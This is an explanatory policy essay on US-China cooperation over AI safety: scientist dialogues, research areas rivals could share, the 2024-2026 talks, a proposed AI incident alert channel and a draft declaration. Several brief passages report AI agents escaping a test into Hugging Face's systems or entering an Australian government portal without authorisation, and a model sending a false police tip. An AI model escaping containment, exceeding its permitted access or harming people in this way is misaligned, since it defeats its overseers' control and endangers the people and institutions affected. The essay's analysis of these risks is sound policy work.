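Chinese companies publish the weights of many strong models, which lets foreign researchers examine them without needing permission. NASA never had that kind of access to a Soviet rocket. But weights do not show how a company trained its model, and a company can stop publishing them at any time.

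### Unofficial dialogues

Four scientists started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning; Stuart Russell of Berkeley; and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. The group has met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. In Beijing it proposed "red lines" for AI development, and in Shanghai it discussed AI systems that might deceive people or escape their control.

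At the London meeting in April 2026, participants turned to hackers and terrorists. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports their warning that groups with minimal technical capacity would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. The full text, which Tsinghua University published in English and Chinese, says the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate. It recommends that governments and developers agree on levels of AI hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delay before release, and write them into a legal compact. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain reported in November fits the warning, though those attacks were of familiar kinds.

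In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares the Venice meeting with the 1955 manifesto by Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell that led to the Pugwash conferences. The comparison is fair, but it shows how little such meetings can achieve by themselves. Pugwash scientists endorsed automatic seismic stations in 1962, but the American and Soviet governments still failed to agree on underground tests. IDAIS participants can likewise draft a compact but cannot sign it. They also attend because they already worry about AI, so their agreement is weak evidence of what other researchers think.

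A broader group produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that its organisers first published in 2025. The new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, all taking part in a personal capacity. The report compares AI safety with aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share safety information. That works partly because a crash of either company's aircraft frightens passengers away from both.

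Scientists from both countries have also worked on the International AI Safety Report, a review of existing research that Bengio chairs. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, contributed to its interim edition in May 2024. Contributors can review published research without revealing secrets, which makes this one of the easiest kinds of cooperation.

### Which research could rivals safely share?

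Bucknall and colleagues examined the risks to a country of cooperating with a rival in four areas of AI safety research: verification mechanisms, protocols (agreed procedures and standards), infrastructure (shared software or computers for safety research), and evaluations (tests of what a model can do). The table summarizes their discussion.

| Area | Advances AI capabilities in general | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
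|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Unlikely | Mostly avoidable | Possible, about chips and data centres | Yes, through a hidden flaw that lets a cheater pass |
| Protocols | No | Minimal | Avoidable | Not directly, but a country could tilt the standards |
| Infrastructure | Possible, but probably slight | Possible, but easier to notice | Depends on the project | Yes, through misuse or tampering |
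| Evaluations | Only indirectly | Yes, by sharing ways to bring out a model's full ability | Yes, for example in tests of hacking | Yes, if testers get access to models |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals would find it easier to cooperate on verification mechanisms and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, but they do not rank the areas further. The case for protocols is clear because the partners mostly write down what they all know. Verification is less certain because the work could expose details of chips, and a partner could build a flaw into the tools. They suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws, which would reduce the risk of a planted flaw more than the risk of exposing chip details.

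They looked at risks and left the benefits for later research. Safer cooperation may also bring fewer benefits, because partners who share only what everyone knows will not learn much. The 1962 data exchange was safe partly because the two sides exchanged so little.

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding, who found that sharing more complex nuclear safety technology required close technical cooperation and much more trust. Much AI safety research resembles the complex kind. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes models both safer and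 more capable.

### Four joint projects

A joint AI project would be easier to accept if it had a shared interface like the Apollo–Soyuz docking ring, which let each country keep the machinery behind it private.

**Shared tests** could have such a boundary. Two countries could agree on the questions and the scoring, run the tests on their own models and exchange only the results. An international network of AI safety institutes has already run a pilot with testing software from Britain and Singapore. Tests for false or biased content would reveal little, and Chinese and American researchers could help each other test models in both languages. Tests for hacking are more useful to governments but harder to share, because the best ones show how to make a model attack a network. The London statement avoids this problem by asking each leading country to develop its own ability to run such tests,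 but the countries would then have to trust each other's results.

**Incident analysis** needs even less contact. Two governments would have to agree on what counts as an AI incident and what a report must include, and each company could then describe what its model did without describing the model itself. The reports could be too vague to help anyone else, as they can be under the Registration Convention of 1975, which lets a government describe its satellites in its own words. A report helps others most when it explains the cause of a failure, but the cause may lie in training methods that the company wants to protect.

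**Verification research** comes closest to the docking project, because both countries would have to accept the same device. The Singapore report recommends research on hardware that would let companies or governments prove they are keeping a promise without exposing secrets. American and Soviet scientists did similar work in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods. Both teams in the 1975 docking wanted it to succeed, but a country that planned to cheat would want the AI device to fail without anyone noticing. Each side would therefore need to inspect the whole device, not only the part that connects to its own equipment.

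**An international laboratory** would have the weakest boundary. Hatz mentions proposals modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre. Bucknall and colleagues discuss a shared computing cluster for safety research, which they compare with CERN and the International Space Station. Partners could save money and more easily notice if a rival made a dangerous advance on the shared machines, but they could also copy each other's methods or use the computers for other work. A cluster with advanced American chips would give Chinese researchers access to hardware that the US government tries to keep from them.

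### Which governments take part?

Official cooperation on AI safety has developed mostly among American allies. In May 2024 the European Union and ten countries, including the United States but not China, signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). That year the American and British safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release.

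China founded its own body, CnAISDA, in June 2025. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), CnAISDA's leaders include Yao and Xue Lan, also of Tsinghua, both of whom have warned that superhuman AI could be deadly. The American institute therefore has official counterparts in China, some of whom already know American researchers through IDAIS and the Singapore meetings.

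The American government is now the one missing from some of these meetings. The 2026 Singapore report lists contributors from the British, Japanese and Korean institutes, the EU's AI Office and a Chinese state research academy, but none from an American government body. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the United States took part only at working level in a UN session on AI governance that summer. American scientists and companies attend without their government, while Chinese experts often come from institutions close to the state.

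In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, expects cooperation to produce its earliest results in preventing misuse by criminals and terrorists. China and the United States could choose kinds of critical infrastructure to protect, write a voluntary list of unacceptable AI hacking activities, and make their labels for AI-generated content compatible. Xiao also cites reports that an OpenAI agent escaped during a test into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and that an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI helped contain it. Anyone can run an open model, so such help does not require the two companies to share anything.

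In the Chinese version that Tsinghua University published, Xiao argues that the main obstacles are now more political than technical, since experts have already discussed many of these problems. The history of space cooperation supports that view, because Soviet scientists could cooperate only when their leaders allowed it. Xiao suggests, among other things, avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions just before talks, which would mostly require restraint from Washington. American officials who credit chip controls for their country's lead would see that as a large concession in return for talks about criminals.

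## What have the United States and China agreed about AI?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had both said publicly that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They had also agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. None of this is legally binding, and neither government has announced who will run the channel or which incidents it will cover. An American official says the two presidents also agreed in November to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, but that promise does not appear in the official Chinese account of their meeting.

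### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments would discuss AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the meeting focused on military uses, and the two teams were badly matched. The Americans sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese team included political and foreign policy officials. Xiao points out that the two governments then held no official talks on AI for more than two years.

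In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed nothing, but each government published the statement in its own account of the meeting. The United States had already adopted this policy in its 2022 review of nuclear forces, so Biden gave up no more than Kennedy did in 1963. Biden and Xi also said that armed forces should develop AI prudently and responsibly, which committed neither country to anything specific.

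### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks and wanted to use them to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. But Quartz (2026) reported in July that the two governments had not settled the attendees, location or agenda. China now wanted technical talks, whereas in Geneva the Americans had brought the technical experts.

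The two sides finally discussed AI on 20 September, during trade negotiations in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a meeting at JPMorgan's headquarters between Bessent, the trade representative Jamieson Greer, Vice Premier He Lifeng and the Chinese trade negotiator Li Chenggang. The Americans proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty. Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them.

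Chinese officials said much less. Their account, *China, US have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, which records that the two sides discussed it. Four days later, the commerce ministry called the discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

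Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The American list is the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both lists.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
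| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, but the Chinese government did not use it in its own passage on the talks. Researchers usually reserve the word for systems far more capable than people, so anyone who took the American title literally might think the dialogue excluded today's models.

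The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). They did not announce a similar document for AI.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent told a New York audience on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to share good ways of testing advanced models before release. He also expected them to share ways of keeping human judgement in command, but warned that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. Exchanging test methods would be a real technical step, but Bucknall and colleagues rated it among the riskier kinds of cooperation between rivals.

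Six days after the speech, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. The United States had also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. On 16 November, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether that would affect the coming summit. The spokeswoman answered that countries should not form closed and exclusive circles in AI, and that the two sides were still in contact about the meeting, according to a Chinese news report (Zeng 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

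Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. Three people have described what was said about AI, or are quoted on it, and their versions differ:

- Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against the safety risks of AI, and make sure that it always stays under human control. This comes from the official Chinese account by Yang and Wang (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*. In that account only Trump uses the term "super intelligence", as a field for more cooperation alongside farm products and energy.
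- Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
- Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries his remarks.

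Bessent first said the military promise was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", which would cover every drone strike. He then spoke of "major military actions", which would exclude most drone strikes and hardly constrain the Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command. Xi's sentence about human control is broad enough to include either version but does not mention weapons or armed forces, so the Chinese account neither confirms nor contradicts Bessent's.

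It is unclear whether the dialogue session planned for November took place. No report of a separate session has appeared, and the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting does not include one. Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue, so either government could count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. The presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for relations in general, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

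### Who answers an alert, and what triggers one?

A warning channel needs an office at each end and a rule for when to use it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Neither government has named the office that will staff its end. Economic officials negotiated the channel, but an alert about a cyberattack would normally go to security agencies.

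Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hot line, which had much more definite terms. The June 1963 memorandum that set up the hot line listed the cable route and the equipment at each end in an annex, and each government promised to deliver messages promptly to its leader. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war.

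AI incidents are harder to define. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, according to ChinaTechNews. Suppose the portal had been Chinese and the rule required reporting under the trigger the Americans proposed, a national security event. American officials would have to learn of the intrusion from the company and then judge how badly it had harmed Chinese security, although Chinese officials would know more about that. The Americans could easily decide it was too small to report.

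A trigger based on observable facts would leave less room for judgement. For example, a government might have to send an alert whenever an AI system run from its territory enters another government's network without permission and the operator cannot confirm that it has stopped. The company would also have to report quickly, which Anthropic did not do after its model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

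Chinese officials might not believe even a prompt alert, because a government that had ordered an attack could call it an accident. A useful alert would therefore include something they could check, such as the addresses of the computers the agent was using. They could then block those addresses and see whether the intrusion ended.

### Wording that both sides could accept

The separate names for the AI talks served much the same purpose as the two deliberately different statements on the orbital ban in 1963. Trump could tell Americans that Xi had accepted his term, while Chinese readers saw only the ordinary word for AI.

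Both governments also avoided mentioning a slowdown in AI development. In September the heads of several American AI companies called for stricter regulation, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that this would require cooperation with China. According to ChinaTechNews, Trump dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, while Chinese state-backed media accused Amodei of spreading fear to give the United States one. After that, neither government could easily endorse a slowdown without seeming to help the other, but both could agree to discuss "risks and benefits".

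Leaving chips out helped both sides attend, although Stanciuc describes export controls as the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Bessent could say the United States had given up nothing for the channel, and China could take part without accepting the controls as legitimate. Because chips were left out, the Commerce Department also broke no promise when it tightened the controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

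The two governments then interpreted the September agreement in opposite ways. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). On 28 September the Chinese foreign ministry said that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, and that China was ready to keep talking with the United States (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026, in Japanese).

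The comparison with 1963 is weaker here because the Soviet and American governments knew exactly what they were giving up, while the flexible wording of 2026 covers a decision the American and Chinese governments have not yet made. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* finds the same problem in the phrase "strategic stability", which both presidents adopted in May but their governments define differently.

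### A declaration on the 1963 pattern

Resolution 1884 welcomed the intentions of the two superpowers, asked every state to keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit, and asked them not to help anyone else put such weapons there. An AI declaration could follow the same pattern and add the rule in Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, which makes governments responsible for their companies. In plain words, a draft might read:

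1. We welcome the intention of the United States and China to keep every decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands.
2. No state should let a machine order or launch a nuclear attack without a human decision.
3. No state should use automated systems to attack hospitals, power grids or the command networks of nuclear forces through computer networks.
4. No state should help or encourage anyone else to do these things.
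5. Each state is responsible for the automated systems that its companies develop or operate, and should authorise and supervise the most capable ones.
6. A state that learns that such a system is out of its operator's control should promptly warn any state it may harm.

The phrase "automated systems" avoids a choice between "AI" and "super intelligence". The table gives a judgement of how the clauses would fare.

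| Clauses | Would both accept it? | How a government could evade it | What it would achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, nuclear launch | Yes, since both have said it already | An officer approves whatever the software recommends | A rule that officials could cite against a bad proposal |
| 3, attacks on civilian and nuclear systems | Perhaps, with an exception for self-defence | Deny the attack, or have human hackers direct the software | Little in wartime, some pressure in peacetime |
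| 4, helping others | Yes | Say that publishing a model is not "helping" | Some use against support for criminals |
| 5, companies | China probably, the United States reluctantly | Issue very easy licences | The most, if supervision is real |
| 6, warnings | Yes, since both have agreed to a channel | Decide that nobody is likely to be harmed | A good deal, with a factual trigger |

Clause 3 could run into the same dispute over exceptions as the anti-satellite talks of 1979. Each government would probably want to keep the right to attack a power grid that supplied enemy forces, and an exception for self-defence would let it decide when that right applied. A rule without exceptions would work better for the command networks of nuclear forces, because an attack on them could frighten a government into launching early, which would endanger the attacker too.

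Clause 5 would change the most. China could present it as existing policy, because it has required companies to register many public AI services with its regulator since 2023. Trump said in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong regulation meant to control or suppress the technology. An American government with that view could still sign, because Article VI sets no standard for supervision, but it would be promising very little.

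The words "develop or operate" would also cause a dispute. Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, and a criminal in another country runs the model on rented chips in Singapore and breaks into an American hospital. If the developer's government is responsible, China must answer for the actions of someone it knows nothing about. China would resist that rule because its companies publish many open-weight models. Holding the operator's government responsible would instead leave Singapore or the criminal's home country to answer for the attack, and nobody would have a reason to test the model before release. A workable compromise might make the developer's government responsible for testing before release, and the government where the model runs responsible for how people use it.

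The two governments would need to choose the form of an agreement as carefully as its wording. A General Assembly resolution would let Trump avoid going through Congress, as one did for Kennedy, but the White House now objects to anything that resembles global regulation, while China wants the United Nations to have the central role. The two governments could instead issue separate statements making the same promises, which other countries could later welcome at the United Nations. Trump could then describe the result as a bilateral deal, and Xi could describe it as a contribution to global governance.

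### Are the talks worth having?

Sceptics in each country suspect that the talks favour the other. Before the September summit, the Heritage Foundation (2026) advised Washington to treat it as a check on earlier commitments and to avoid strategic concessions. Asia Times (2026) describes Chinese commentators who thought the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, and who expected it to tighten controls anyway, which it did. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), thinks both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI too highly as a means of competition to take aggressive action together. The record so far supports her, because the only specific limit both governments have published is that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which neither wanted to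 give to a machine.

Supporters answer that talks can be useful before they produce any limit. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials say that talks on AI safety give Washington insight into Chinese advances and weaknesses. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, values contacts between working officials, which could make the relationship depend less on the two presidents. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the consultant George Chen says that progress on easier subjects such as farm trade can build trust. The space record also partly supports the case for talks. After the Soviet Union refused an orbital ban in 1962, both sides still had a worked-out idea to return to once relations improved.

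That argument assumes that the talks will continue through a bad year in relations, which is less likely because they are part of the trade negotiations. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If it collapses, the same officials would have to keep the AI channel going while fighting over tariffs, with no signed agreement behind the channel. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could give the channel a named office in each country and a written trigger without settling anything about chips or slowing AI development.
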